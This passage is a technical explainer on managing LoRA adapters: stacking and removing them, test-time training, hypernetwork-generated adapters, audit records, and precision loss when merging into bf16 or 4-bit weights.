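At full strength the model lost 10.5 points on GSM8K and 18.3 on HumanEval, or about 30 of the 164 programming problems. In a rerun with newer test software, the GSM8K loss was 9.2 points, the figure quoted earlier. In that rerun, adding the Llama 3 adapter to the four sound ones lowered the GSM8K score from 61.5% to 38.1%, while adding the near-empty one lowered it by 0.3 points.

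Halving every update brought GSM8K back to within 0.2 points of the base model, but HumanEval stayed 6.7 points down. Reducing the strength further to 0.3 lowered GSM8K to 67.5%. Half strength also halves any benefit from the adapters, and these provided little. The mathematics adapter raised MATH-500 by one point on its own, less than the test's standard error of 1.6, and the code adapter lowered HumanEval by three points. The study therefore shows that half strength protects the base model's abilities, but not that it keeps the benefits of useful adapters.

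A more elaborate method, TIES, discards small changes and resolves sign conflicts between adapters. It scored 71.2% on GSM8K and 54.3% on HumanEval, about the same as half strength. But its result is not a plain sum of the adapter files, so removing one adapter requires recomputing the combination from the rest.

Applied alone, the adapters changed Llama's GSM8K score by about −4.7 (mathematics), −5.3 (general language), −2.2 (code) and +1.6 points (medicine). These changes sum to −10.6, almost exactly the loss when the adapters were applied together. Testing each adapter separately would have predicted that loss, so it does not show that effects fail to add.

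Results on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 were different. Two of the four candidate adapters failed the check on the base model because their settings named earlier versions of it. Of the two that passed, the mathematics adapter alone raised the GSM8K score by 2.9 points, and the general adapter alone lowered it by 13.3. Adding these effects predicts a loss of 10.4 points, but the two adapters together lowered the score by 5.1. Removing the mathematics adapter from the pair would lower the score by 8.2 points, from 44.7% to 36.5%, which is nearly three times what the adapter gained alone. The gap between the predicted and actual joint loss is about twice the sampling error, so it is suggestive but not conclusive.

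### Adapters trained on top of other adapters

A developer who already has one adapter can train the next on the base model alone or with the existing adapter attached. The choice determines what happens when someone removes the older adapter.

In the two-layer model, suppose an adapter trained in March sets a = 1, which gives an output of 9. In June the developer trains b to raise the output to 12.

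| | June adapter trained on the base alone | June adapter trained with March attached |
|---|---|---|
| Learned value of b | 3 | 1 |
| June adapter alone | 2 × 6 = 12 | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| Both adapters | 3 × 6 = 18 | 3 × 4 = 12 |

A June adapter trained on the base alone works by itself but overshoots when stacked with the March adapter. Training it with the March adapter attached makes the stack correct, but removing March then leaves an output of 8. The June adapter is then running on a model it was not trained on, and nobody has tested the combination.

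Neddo and colleagues trained their patches in sequence because they expected independently trained ones to interfere with each other. They do not see this as a significant drawback, since they release patches one at a time anyway, but it becomes one if an early patch turns out to be faulty, because later patches depend on it. This dependence is common in continual learning. Qiao and Mahdavi (2026) note in *Merge before Forget* that current methods often freeze the earlier adapters and use them to help new ones learn.

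Only the newest adapter in a sequence can be removed without creating an untested model. Ten adapters allow 1,024 combinations, but the developer has built only eleven of them, the base model and the stack after each addition. To remove the third adapter properly, the developer has to retrain the fourth through tenth in order, because they were trained with the third attached. An adapter trained in sequence has the same file format as one trained independently, so the developer must record which adapters were attached during training, with their hashes and scales.

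Giving later adapters a low rank may limit forgetting of earlier tasks. *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (Marchetta, Alessandroni and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified model that learns one task fully and then a second through LoRA. Raising the adapter's rank helped with the second task only until the rank matched the number of dimensions that task needed, while forgetting of the first task kept growing with rank.

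### What right angles protect

Orthogonal low-rank adaptation, or O-LoRA, tries to prevent interference during training. In this method, which Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) presented in *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning*, each task gets its own adapter while the earlier ones stay frozen. The model then applies the sum of all adapters to every request. During training, a penalty pushes the new adapter to write in directions at right angles to those of the earlier ones. *Orthogonal Low-rank Adaptation in Lie Groups for Continual Learning* (2025) writes the condition as

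BᵢᵀBₜ = 0

for the new adapter t and every earlier adapter i. Each column of the new B must be at right angles to each column of the old ones. B₁ = (1, 2, 0) and B₂ = (0, 0, 1) meet the condition. The first adapter writes only to the first two outputs and the second only to the third, so neither can cancel or amplify the other's contribution within the layer.

The condition leaves several kinds of interference open:

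- It restricts B but not A, so an adapter can still respond to requests that have nothing to do with its task. In the example, the second adapter adds 2 to the third output for the input (1, 1, 1), whichever task that input belongs to.
- It applies to each layer separately. In the two-layer model, a and b are in different layers, so the term ab remains.
- It compares adapters with one another and not with W₀. A new adapter can still disrupt something the base model does.
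- It is only a penalty, so training can leave some overlap.

A matrix with 4,096 outputs also has room for at most 256 mutually orthogonal rank-16 adapters, because each one uses 16 output dimensions. Wang and colleagues say that the method needs further study for hundreds of tasks.

After T5-large was trained on fifteen language tasks in sequence, its average accuracy was 69.6% with the penalty and 61.2% without it. Fine-tuning a separate model for each task gave 78.1%. The penalty also reduced the loss of general knowledge. An instruction-tuned LLaMA-7B scored 37.5% on MMLU before learning five more tasks, and afterwards scored 33.6% with the penalty and 28.6% without it. Guessing gives 25%.

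Rahimi Azghan and colleagues attribute much of the remaining loss to applying every adapter to every request. On their more varied set of tasks, O-LoRA lost about 10 points on earlier tasks even with Llama-2-13B. They then tested their own adapters on T5-large, with and without a penalty designed to control interference within a layer more tightly. When they summed all the adapters, the model lost 23 to 30 points without the penalty and 9 to 13 with it. Adding a router that chooses the adapter for each request cut the loss to 0.01 points.

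Work outside language models also suggests that making adapters orthogonal helps but is not enough. *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025) reports that the accuracy of merged adapters drops significantly as they become less orthogonal. In *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) made pairs of adapters for an image generator strictly orthogonal by letting only one adapter contribute to each output number. The images matched the intended content no better than those made by simply adding the adapters. Human judges preferred simple addition in 81.3% of comparisons, mainly because the orthogonal method reduced image quality.

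### Rolling back one adapter

The procedure for removing a faulty adapter from an unmerged stack assumes that the operator has recorded the hashes and scales of everything in the stack and saved the model's answers to a fixed set of prompts after adding each adapter.

1. Detach the adapter. Let requests in progress finish or cancel them, unload the adapter from every server and block it from loading again. If a router chooses adapters, delete the adapter's routing key too. Leave the scales of the remaining adapters as they were.
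2. Clear the caches. These include the key-value cache, which may hold text processed with the adapter attached, and any store of finished answers that the service reuses.
3. Compare the hashes of the base model's files with the recorded ones, and do the same for each remaining adapter. Aharon and colleagues hashed the base model's settings file and only its first three weight files, which would miss a change in a later one.
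4. Run the fixed prompts and compare the answers. If the faulty adapter was the newest, the answers should match those saved just before it was added. If it was an older one, no saved answers exist for the remaining combination, so the operator can load the same files on a clean server and compare the two.
5. Retest what remains, unless it is a stack that the operator has already tested with the same software and settings.

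The prompt comparison has to use the same precision and sampling settings, with random sampling turned off. Small rounding differences between batches can still change a word, so comparing next-word probabilities is more reliable than comparing finished text.

The prompts used to check that a faulty adapter has been removed should include some whose answers it is known to have changed. Aharon and colleagues ran ten short prompts with and without each of their adapters. The working code adapter left the model's top choice for the next word unchanged on eight of them, so only two prompts would have shown, by that measure, that it was still attached. The Llama 3 adapter also left eight unchanged and looked like an ordinary adapter, although it lowered the model's GSM8K score by more than 20 points. A short comparison can confirm that two servers run the same weights, but it is a poor test of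 whether those weights work well.

The retest has to cover the remaining adapters' tasks, as the Mistral pair shows, and also the removed adapter's task. Users will still ask the questions that adapter handled, and the model may now answer them badly without any sign that an update is missing.

### What rollback restores and what it leaves

Detaching an adapter leaves the base weights exactly as they were. The server never added the adapter to them, so removing it requires no subtraction and introduces no rounding error.

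Removing an adapter does not change text that the model produced while the adapter was attached. Suppose an adapter made a shop's assistant promise refunds within 60 days when the limit was 30. The wrong figure may remain in emails, help pages and saved conversations. When a customer returns to an old conversation, the assistant reads it as part of the prompt and may repeat the 60-day limit, even though the adapter is gone. The operator has to find those conversations through the request log and correct them or start new ones.

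The company may also have collected data during that time, such as transcripts and customer ratings. If it trains a later adapter on this data, the new adapter can learn the refund error, even if no other adapter is attached to the base model during training. The new adapter's hash and settings would not show a connection to the faulty one, and detaching the faulty adapter would not correct the new one.

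To find such adapters, the developer needs to know which adapters produced each training example. If a request log records adapter hashes, the developer can remove the affected transcripts and retrain only the adapters that were trained on them. Otherwise, the developer has to discard every transcript from the period when the faulty adapter was in service, including those produced without it.

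## Adapters trained for a single task and then discarded

An operator who deletes each adapter after one use never has to remove it from a stack. In test-time training, a program trains a new adapter when a task arrives and uses it for that task alone:

1. Collect the examples that come with the task.
2. Expand them into a larger training set, for instance by reordering or transforming them.
3. Train a fresh LoRA adapter on that set for a few hundred steps at most, with the base weights frozen.
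4. Answer with the adapter attached.
5. Delete the adapter and start the next task from the base model.

With ordinary prompting, the model only reads the examples in the request, while test-time training also uses them to change the weights. Several newer systems follow the same steps but keep the adapter, so an auditor has to check whether each system discards its adapter after answering.

### Test-time training on ARC puzzles

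The idea is older than today's language models, but Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) showed how much it could improve them in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*. They tested it on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows two to seven pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The system must apply that rule to a new grid. It gets two attempts, and only an exact match counts.

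Suppose a puzzle has three pairs of input and output grids. The program hides the output of one pair and trains the model to predict it from the other two, which gives three practice puzzles. Swapping the order of the two visible pairs doubles that to six. The program then rotates, flips, shifts or enlarges all the grids of a practice puzzle in the same way, so that the puzzle still has one consistent rule. With 20 such transformations plus the originals, six practice puzzles become 126. Akyürek and colleagues capped the set at 250 examples and trained a rank-128 adapter on it in two passes, two examples at a time, for at most 250 steps. Training and answering took about 12 hours per 100 puzzles on one A100 GPU, or about seven minutes per puzzle.

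An eight-billion-weight Llama model solved 18.3% of the public evaluation puzzles with the examples in its prompt and 47.1% with test-time training. The system with test-time training also answered each puzzle in several rotated and flipped versions and chose the final answer by vote, so training may not explain the whole gain. The researchers had first fine-tuned all the model's weights on synthetic puzzles, so each adapter fits only that altered model and not the released Llama.

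The results depend heavily on how the program builds the training set. In tests on 80 puzzles with a one-billion-weight model, the full method solved 29. It solved 18 when trained on the pairs themselves instead of practice puzzles, and 13 without the transformations. With one adapter shared by all the puzzles, it solved 22, which favours training a new adapter for each.

General models have since surpassed these ARC scores. The paper's comparison lists OpenAI's o3 at 82.8%, and later models have scored higher. The method's results on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 mostly text-based reasoning tasks, are more relevant to ordinary use. With ten examples per task and rank-64 adapters, average accuracy rose from 50.5% with prompting to 57.8%. Twelve tasks gained at least two points, but two lost at least that much, and accuracy at evaluating logical expressions fell from 85.7% to 80.4%. An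 operator who trains and deletes an adapter within minutes cannot find out whether it helped or hurt accuracy on that task.

On BIG-Bench Hard, unlike on ARC, a single adapter trained on all the tasks did better than separate ones, because training on some tasks improved performance on others. Deleting every adapter loses that benefit, which is one reason for later systems to keep them.

### Training data that the model writes itself

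A task may come with a document instead of worked examples. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which a model reads a passage and writes statements that follow from it. SEAL trains a rank-32 adapter on the passage and the statements, then tests the adapted model on questions about the passage without showing it the passage again.

| Training for Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy without the passage in the prompt |
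|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and the model's own statements | 39.7% |
| The passage and statements by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| SEAL, after learning to write better statements | 47.0% |

None of these figures shows a gain over prompting. Zweiger and colleagues chose passages that the model can fully understand when they are in the prompt, so including the passage there is the better choice when it fits.

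SEAL learns to write better statements by trial and error. In each round, the model writes five sets of statements for each of 50 passages, and the program trains three adapters on each set from different random seeds. Training these 750 adapters takes about six hours on two GPUs. For each passage, the program picks the set whose adapters answered best and fine-tunes the model to write more statements like it. The program can then discard the 750 adapters, but the model that will write the next training data has already changed based on their scores. An auditor would need the scores and the selected statements to explain that change later.

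In the main tests, every adapter starts from the same weights, so each one lasts for a single passage. But Zweiger and colleagues want updates to last, and they also tried applying them one after another to the same model. Accuracy on earlier passages fell as the updates accumulated. SEAL is therefore a single-use method if the operator restores the base model after each passage, and a form of continual learning otherwise.

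Zweiger and colleagues also let a small model choose the transformations, learning rate and number of passes for ARC puzzles. Its choices led to a correct answer in 29 of 40 attempts, compared with 8 of 40 before it had learned to choose. The test used only eight puzzles, all picked because test-time training could solve them. Because the model, rather than the developer, chooses the training settings in a system like this, the program has to log them for every adapter.

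### Networks that write an adapter in one pass

A developer can train a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs the weights of another network, to produce LoRA matrices. The slow training happens once. After that, the developer can produce an adapter without further training by running the hypernetwork on its input.

*Text-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) trains a hypernetwork to generate an adapter from a short description of a task. The hypernetwork has up to 55 million weights, and its rank-8 adapters modify two kinds of matrix in the language model Mistral-7B. Averaged over ten benchmarks, the model scored 55.8% alone, 61.0% with three examples in the prompt and 67.7% with a generated adapter. One ordinary adapter trained on all 479 of the hypernetwork's training tasks scored 66.3%, so fitting the adapter to the task accounted for only 1.4 points of the 6.7-point gain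 over prompting.

The description also has to match the task. In a separate test, with a hypernetwork trained to copy existing adapters, matching descriptions gave an average of 73.3% and descriptions from other tasks gave 51.4%, which is worse than using no adapter. A Text-to-LoRA adapter can be discarded after use, since the same hypernetwork can regenerate it from the same description, but it can also be kept and reused for every later request for that task.

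*Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) generates adapters from documents instead of descriptions. Context distillation, the usual way to train a document into an adapter, trains the model without the document to imitate the answers it gives with the document in its prompt. *Doc-to-LoRA* uses a hypernetwork that learns to predict the adapter this training would produce. The method splits a long text into chunks of up to 8,000 tokens, generates a rank-8 adapter for each, and stacks their matrices, so five chunks give an adapter of rank 40.

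On one set of long documents, writing the adapter took 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, while context distillation with 25 generated questions took 465 seconds and gave worse answers. The adapter was less accurate than putting the text in the prompt. A two-billion-weight Gemma model with the adapter reached 82.5% of its prompted score on short reading passages, and only about half on two of the three long-document sets. With the adapter, the server no longer has to process or cache the document for every question, but this helps only if the adapter is reused after the first question.

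### Which newer systems really discard the adapter

*Can Test-Time Reconstruction Close the Loop on Latent Reasoning?* (2026) describes a strict form of per-question training, in which the program trains a LoRA update on the question alone, without a known answer, and then restores the original weights. *MoEGen* (2026) generates a new adapter for every input. It stores compact codes that steer a shared hypernetwork, so a reviewer has no collection of adapter files to examine.

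Other systems keep their adapters for reuse. In *Agentic-TTT* (2026), the model chooses, for each query, whether to add it to a pool of related queries, train an adapter on a pool, load an adapter it trained earlier, or answer with the base model. An adapter trained for a few queries can thus be used for many later ones, and the operator has in effect an adapter library that nobody planned.

*Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) aims to make adapters reusable, and replaces Doc-to-LoRA's layer-by-layer output with a hypernetwork that writes the whole adapter together. *Internalizer* (2026) does similar work for DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion weights. With the adapter attached and no document in the prompt, the model correctly predicted the next token of unseen documents of up to 4,096 tokens 84.9% of the time, about 22 percentage points more often than the base model. *Internalizer*'s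 developers expect users to compute adapters ahead of time, store them, and swap them in for each request.

### What deletion protects and what it hides

Deleting the adapter after each task automatically undoes its update. If a puzzle's examples teach an adapter the wrong rule, the faulty weights are gone after about seven minutes, and no later adapter trains on top of them. Forgetting can't build up as it does over SEAL's sequence of updates, because every task starts from the same base weights, which have a known hash. The adapter's answer remains, and can end up in later training data like any other output.

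The drawback is that nobody reviews the weights before they are used. Doc-to-LoRA can write an adapter in a fifth of a second. A program could compute spectral statistics almost as fast, but the detectors that use them have failed on adapters made by training methods outside their calibration data. For a detector calibrated on ordinary LoRA files, a hypernetwork is one of those methods.

A reviewer can instead examine the components that produce the adapters in advance. Doc-to-LoRA's hypernetwork is a fixed set of 309 million weights, which its owner can hash, sign and test on hostile documents. The same checks work for the training program and the base model. The input remains a risk because, in test-time training, whoever sends the task also supplies the training data. A malicious user, or a document that an innocent user pasted from a website, can therefore shape the weights directly.

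A harmless input can also produce an adapter that hurts the model's performance. Charakorn and colleagues used Doc-to-LoRA to generate an adapter from the single sentence "You are a useful assistant." With that adapter, the model's score on unrelated reading questions fell from 0.201 to 0.096, a drop that safety tests of the base model would not have caught. The researchers suspect the hypernetwork learned to treat every later question as being about the document, because all its training questions were.

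An adapter generated from a document can be checked before use. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) describes attaching the adapter and questioning the model without the document in the prompt, so the answers reveal what the adapter holds. A server could ask a few such questions automatically. The published examples are single runs, and their accuracy depends on how faithful the hypernetwork is. The check would reveal an adapter's main subject more reliably than it would reveal an instruction hidden in one paragraph.

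*LiST* (2026) avoids the problem by creating no new weights at inference time. For each input, it searches for the best mixture of adapters that a developer has already trained and frozen. If the search finds no improvement, it uses a preset mixture. A reviewer can inspect every adapter beforehand and rebuild any mixture from a log of its proportions, though nobody will have tested most of the mixtures.

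### Keeping every adapter

If someone discovers a bad answer after the adapter has been deleted, the auditor has the base model, the question and the answer, but not the adapter weights that helped produce it. The most direct remedy is to keep the adapters. The table shows how much storage this would require at 10,000 tasks a day, with two bytes per weight.

| Adapter | Approximate size | One year at 10,000 a day |
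|---|---|---|
| Test-time training on ARC, Llama 3 8B, rank 128 | 600 MB | 2,200 TB |
| SEAL, Qwen2.5-7B, rank 32 | 160 MB | 590 TB |
| Text-to-LoRA, Mistral-7B, rank 8 | 7 MB | 25 TB |
| Doc-to-LoRA, Gemma-2-2B, rank 8, one chunk | 5 MB | 17 TB |

These estimates come from the shapes of the matrices, and the SEAL figure assumes that the adapter covers all the attention and feed-forward matrices. Hypernetwork adapters are small enough to keep. Keeping the rank-128 adapters from test-time training is impractical, at least for a small operator, because each one is built for a single answer and takes as much space as a small model.

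Keeping the adapter gives an auditor the best evidence. The auditor can attach it to the model, repeat the question, try related questions, and measure the weights with tools developed after the adapter ran. Keeping a random 1% of adapters would reduce storage a hundredfold and still give a fair picture of typical adapters, but would almost certainly miss the one behind a particular complaint.

### Keeping the recipe

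The operator could instead keep everything needed to train the adapter again:

- the hash of the base model and the precision at which the software loaded it;
- the training examples, or the original task and the exact version of the program that expands it;
- the random seed;
- the rank, α, target matrices, learning rate, batch size and number of steps;
- the optimiser, which is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, and its settings;
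- the versions of the training software and the type and number of GPUs.

An ARC puzzle with seven pairs of full-size grids is about 30 kilobytes of text, so storing a year of recipes at the same rate takes roughly 110 gigabytes. Retraining one disputed adapter takes about seven minutes of GPU time, and retraining a whole day's adapters to find out which other answers had the same fault would take about 1,200 GPU-hours.

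The recipe for recreating a discarded adapter has to include any training text a model wrote. SEAL samples its training statements at random, so running it on the same passage again would produce different training data. If a system updates the same weights repeatedly, the recipe for one update also includes all the updates before it.

Recipes work best for adapters generated by hypernetworks. The recipe is little more than the input text and the hash of the hypernetwork, and rerunning it takes under a second. *vSFT* (2026), in which an agent updates its weights in response to a supervisor's written feedback, builds on this property. People can store and edit such adapters as text and turn them into weights only when needed. An auditor can read the text, but may not be able to tell from it everything the resulting weights do.

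#### Why the same recipe can give a different adapter

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A GPU adds thousands of products for each output of a matrix multiplication, in an order that depends on the chip, the software routine and the batch size.

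Doc-to-LoRA turns an input into an adapter in a single pass through a hypernetwork, without any training in between. The same hypernetwork can write the adapter for all layers at once, which is faster, or one layer at a time, which takes less memory. Charakorn and colleagues describe the two modes as mathematically equivalent and attribute any difference in performance to floating-point effects. On one benchmark, the faster mode scored 0.857 relative to prompting and the slower mode scored 0.844. On two others, the slower mode scored slightly higher.

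Training can enlarge such differences, because each step computes its gradients from the weights left by the previous step. Akyürek and colleagues used AdamW, a common optimiser that adds to this effect by dividing each gradient by its recent typical size. In the first step, it therefore moves almost every weight that has a gradient by about the full learning rate, however small the gradient. Suppose rounding makes one gradient +0.000001 on the original GPU and −0.000001 on the auditor's. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the weight goes up by 0.0001 on one machine and down by 0.0001 on the other. This gap of 0.0002 is a hundred times the difference between the gradients, and the next step starts with that gap.

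The retrained file will then have a different hash from the original even though the operator recorded everything honestly, so the auditor has to compare the behaviour of several retrained adapters instead. If four out of five repeat a dangerous answer, the training data probably caused it. If none does, the original may have been an unlucky run or the operator may have supplied a false recipe, and the reruns can't distinguish the two. Using the same type of GPU, the same software and settings that force a fixed order of operations makes an exact match much more likely, but usually slows training.

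### Keeping only summary statistics

The smallest record is a few measurements of each weight difference, such as its size and spectral entropy. Each ARC adapter changes 161 matrices, so five numbers per matrix would take about three kilobytes per adapter, or 12 gigabytes for the year's 3.65 million adapters.

These statistics let an operator notice that one customer's adapters have suddenly tripled in size, or pick out an extreme adapter to study while its recipe still exists. Nobody can use them to recover the weights, reproduce the answer, or test a suspicion about something they don't measure. They are more useful for checking a recipe. An auditor can retrain the adapter from several seeds and see whether the recorded values fall within the range of the new ones. Values far outside that range suggest that the recipe is wrong, but values inside it are only weak evidence that it is right,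 because tampering can change the statistics less than ordinary variation between runs does.

Under a workable policy, the operator keeps a hash, a recipe and the statistics for every adapter, and keeps the weights long enough for complaints to arrive. Thirty days of rank-128 ARC adapters at 10,000 a day would take about 180 terabytes. The operator keeps the weights longer for adapters with unusual statistics or disputed answers.

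Keeping the recipe also undoes some of the privacy gained by deleting the adapter, because the recipe contains the user's own examples or documents. If the user asks the company to erase that material, the company has to delete both the recipe and any stored adapter.

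## What happens when an adapter is merged into the base weights

An operator who wants to keep an update permanently can merge its adapter. The software adds ΔW to the stored base weights once, and the server then runs an ordinary model with no adapter attached. Mathematically, this is equivalent to running the base model with the adapter attached, but the software must round each sum before storing it, which affects how much of the update reaches users and how much an auditor can recover later.

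### Why operators merge

An unmerged adapter slows the model down, and by a larger percentage when the base weights use fewer bits. *EpiLoRA* (2026) reports that, when the server handled one request at a time, one unmerged rank-64 adapter increased Qwen3-8B's latency by 16% with 16-bit base weights, 26% with 8-bit weights and 43% with 4-bit weights. Lower precision speeds up the base model's computation but not the adapter's. *Scale-QLoRA* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured a slowdown of 5.6% on prefill and 24% on decode with a 4-bit model, though in a single run. The slowdown was much smaller in Punica's tests, which used large batches.

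A merged model is also simpler to deploy, since even a server with no adapter code can load it. It needs no router, so merging old adapters stops a library from growing.

After merging an adapter, the operator can no longer batch requests for different adapters together on one shared base. Merging is therefore much better suited to a correction meant for every user than to an adapter for one customer.

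### The operation

The software carries out the same steps for each adapted matrix:

1. It multiplies B by A and by the scale, which gives ΔW at the full size of the base matrix.
2. It adds ΔW to W₀ entry by entry.
3. It rounds each sum to the number format in which the model stores its weights.
4. It writes the result over W₀.

Hugging Face's PEFT library has two functions for merging an adapter. `merge_and_unload()` returns a standalone model and drops A and B from memory. `merge_adapter()` keeps them so that `unmerge_adapter()` can later subtract ΔW. An operator who uses `merge_and_unload()`, saves the result over the base model and deletes the adapter file no longer has the matrices needed to compute ΔW and subtract it.

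Without the rounding in step 3, merging would be almost exact. *Open Vision Banana* (2026), a framework for image understanding, combined several adapters into one by stacking their matrices, then compared the result with the weighted sum of the originals on three layers. The largest difference was about four billionths. The reported scores are still for the 16-bit export, because that is what users of the released model run.

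### Gaps between bfloat16 numbers

Many developers release their models in bfloat16 (bf16), which uses one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. The seven fraction bits allow 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next, so the gap between neighbouring values doubles at every power of two.

| Size of the weight | Gap between neighbouring values | Change needed to reach the next value |
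|---|---|---|
| 0.0156 to 0.0313 | 0.000122 | 0.000061 |
| 0.0625 to 0.125 | 0.000488 | 0.000244 |
| 0.125 to 0.25 | 0.000977 | 0.000488 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.0078 | 0.0039 |

The bf16 format can store a weight of 0.10009766 exactly. If the adapter adds 0.0002, the sum is 0.10029766, which falls between the adjacent bf16 values 0.10009766 and 0.10058594. The first is closer, so the software stores the old value and the update is lost. If the adapter adds 0.0003, the sum rounds up to 0.10058594, and the weight changes by 0.000488 instead of 0.0003. Rounding therefore deletes small changes and enlarges some of the others.

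#### Unmerging

Subtracting ΔW from the merged weight usually restores the original weight. Rounding puts the merged weight at most half the gap between adjacent floating-point numbers from the true sum. Subtracting the same ΔW gives a number within half a gap of the original weight, which then rounds back to the original.

This reasoning fails when the sum crosses a power of two, because the gap changes there. Suppose the weight is 0.12451172 and the adapter adds 0.0009. The sum, 0.12541172, is above 0.125, where the gap is 0.000977, so it rounds to 0.125. Subtracting 0.0009 gives 0.1241, which rounds to 0.12402344, one gap below the starting weight.

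Merging and unmerging the same adapter a second time still gives 0.12402344, so repeating the cycle does not increase the error, though a different adapter can move the weight another step. Only weights close to a power of two are at risk, so the model's answers are likely to change little, but changing even one weight changes the file's hash. An operator who needs the certified base back should reload it from the published files instead of unmerging.

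### How much of a small update survives

In *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026) of Abacus.AI measured the loss on a version of NVIDIA's Nemotron-3.5 with 120 billion weights. They wanted to correct a few habits in long programming tasks, such as declaring a task finished too early, without disturbing the rest of the model, so they kept the update tiny. Its typical entry was about 1.5% of a bf16 gap, and only 2.6% of the entries reached half a gap.

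The adapter was merged into two of NVIDIA's releases of the model, one in bf16 and one that mixes 8-bit and 4-bit weights. The table compares the Frobenius norm of the resulting change in the stored weights with the norm of the update before rounding.

| Matrices | Norm of the update | Kept in the bf16 release | Kept in the low-precision release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.029 | 34% | 12% (8-bit) |
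| Mamba layers, an alternative to attention | 0.094 | 32% | 8% (8-bit) |
| Shared experts | 0.074 | 37% | 0% (4-bit) |
| All adapted matrices | 0.123 | 34% | 7% |

The 34% overstates how much of the training survives. The few weights that changed each moved by at least a whole gap, so the surviving change points in a different direction from the trained one. The cosine between the two was about 0.26 in bf16, so the length of the surviving change along the trained direction is only about 9% of the original (0.34 × 0.26).

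An ordinary LoRA adapter trained on the same data kept the same share of its norm and lost most of its benchmark gain once merged. An evaluation of the unmerged adapter would not have shown this loss, because it tests a different model from the one users get.

These figures describe an unusually small update. The share of it that survived rounding to bf16 rose from 7% after five training steps to 34% at step 100 and 38% at the end. The working public adapters that Aharon and colleagues merged had norms between 1.1 and 16.6 on a much smaller model, so rounding probably removed a smaller share of them. The updates at risk are small, targeted corrections, which the operator of a continually updated model would make most often.

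Three other comparisons point the same way, though none isolates the cause as clearly:

- *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) compares merged and unmerged adapters on 3,406 test prompts. Its researchers decided beforehand to accept merged results only if at least 99% of the answers agreed and the three main rates differed by no more than two percentage points. Most rates differed little, but merging weakened one training method on both models tested, which fits a small, spread-out update being lost to rounding. They used unmerged adapters for nearly all their results.
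- In the Hugging Face forum thread *Model merging leads to different output*, a user compared the 4,096 numbers that a text-embedding model produced for one example before and after merging. About a tenth were identical, and the typical difference was 0.046. A reply called some loss of precision inevitable. The thread has no accuracy test, so the effect on the user's task is unknown.
- *Sol-H3* (2026), about speeding up the generative model MiniMax-H3, gives 24.8 seconds per run with merged bf16 weights. Separate adapters took about 26.3 seconds, some 6% longer, and the two methods gave different outputs.

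#### Training on the rounded weights

Sandha and colleagues avoid the loss by rounding during training. At every step, they add ΔW to the base, round the sum exactly as it will be rounded for release, and measure the model's errors with the rounded weights. The gradient then updates A and B as though no rounding had happened. Rounding still discards about two thirds of the update's norm, but training now improves the part that remains. The bf16 model scored 69.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, compared with 60.7 for the base.

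In ordinary LoRA, the developer trains the unmerged adapter, and merging approximates it. When training uses rounded merged weights instead, the merged model is the trained version, and attaching A and B at full precision would run a model that nobody optimised. An operator who archives such an adapter for an audit also has to archive the rounding procedure.

### Merging into a quantized base

Formats with 4 bits per weight have much wider gaps between the values they can store. NVFP4, NVIDIA's format, divides a matrix into blocks of 16 weights. Each weight is stored as 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign, times a scale shared by the whole block. If the scale is 0.02, the block can hold only 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.12 and their negatives. A weight of 0.06 must increase by about 0.01 before it rounds to 0.08. If an adapter adds only 0.005, the weight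 rounds back to 0.06, even though that change is about twenty times the bf16 gap at 0.06.

The obvious way to merge is to expand the codes into ordinary numbers, add ΔW and quantize the result again. Li and colleagues at the computing company Crusoe tested this on several models. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model and task | Base model | Adapter attached | Merged by plain rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
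| Llama-3.1-8B (NVFP4), bank customers' questions | 49.2 | 93.0 | 55.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (NVFP4), news topics | 76.3 | 93.7 | 80.4 |
| gpt-oss-120B (MXFP4), bank customers' questions | 73.9 | 91.7 | 90.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (MXFP4), news topics | 33.6 | 90.4 | 86.8 |

On the Llama model, merging removed most of what the adapter had learned. Li and colleagues explain that a more precise quantizer doesn't help because the base weights already sit exactly on values that the format can represent. After a small update, the closest representable block is usually the old one, so a quantizer that minimises rounding error returns the old weights and erases the update. The old block was the best fit for 99.4% of the 140,000 blocks they checked.

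The losses were much smaller on the two large models, which use MXFP4, a related 4-bit format. Because the two groups differ in model, size and format, the table can't show which of these matters. A separate experiment by Li and colleagues indicated that the rounding rule mattered more than the format. GPTQ, a quantizer that uses sample text to compensate for its own errors, kept 94% of the adapter's gain on the bank questions, while plain rounding kept 15%.

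#### Changing only the scales

Training on the rounded weights also solves the problem here, and merging then loses at most 0.2 points. But the merge rewrites 7% to 8% of the bytes that hold the codes, and the result depends on the quantizer. Li and colleagues found no two NVFP4 quantization outputs that matched bit for bit, and differences between ordinary rounding rules lowered accuracy by about a point on the task they measured.

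Scale-QLoRA trains a low-rank correction to the block scales of a quantized model and leaves the codes, which make up about 90% of the model file, unchanged. During training, the program rounds each new scale to a value that the format can store, so merging only writes those scales into the file. In four Llama models adapted with Scale-QLoRA, all 224 code matrices that its developers compared matched the base model's exactly.

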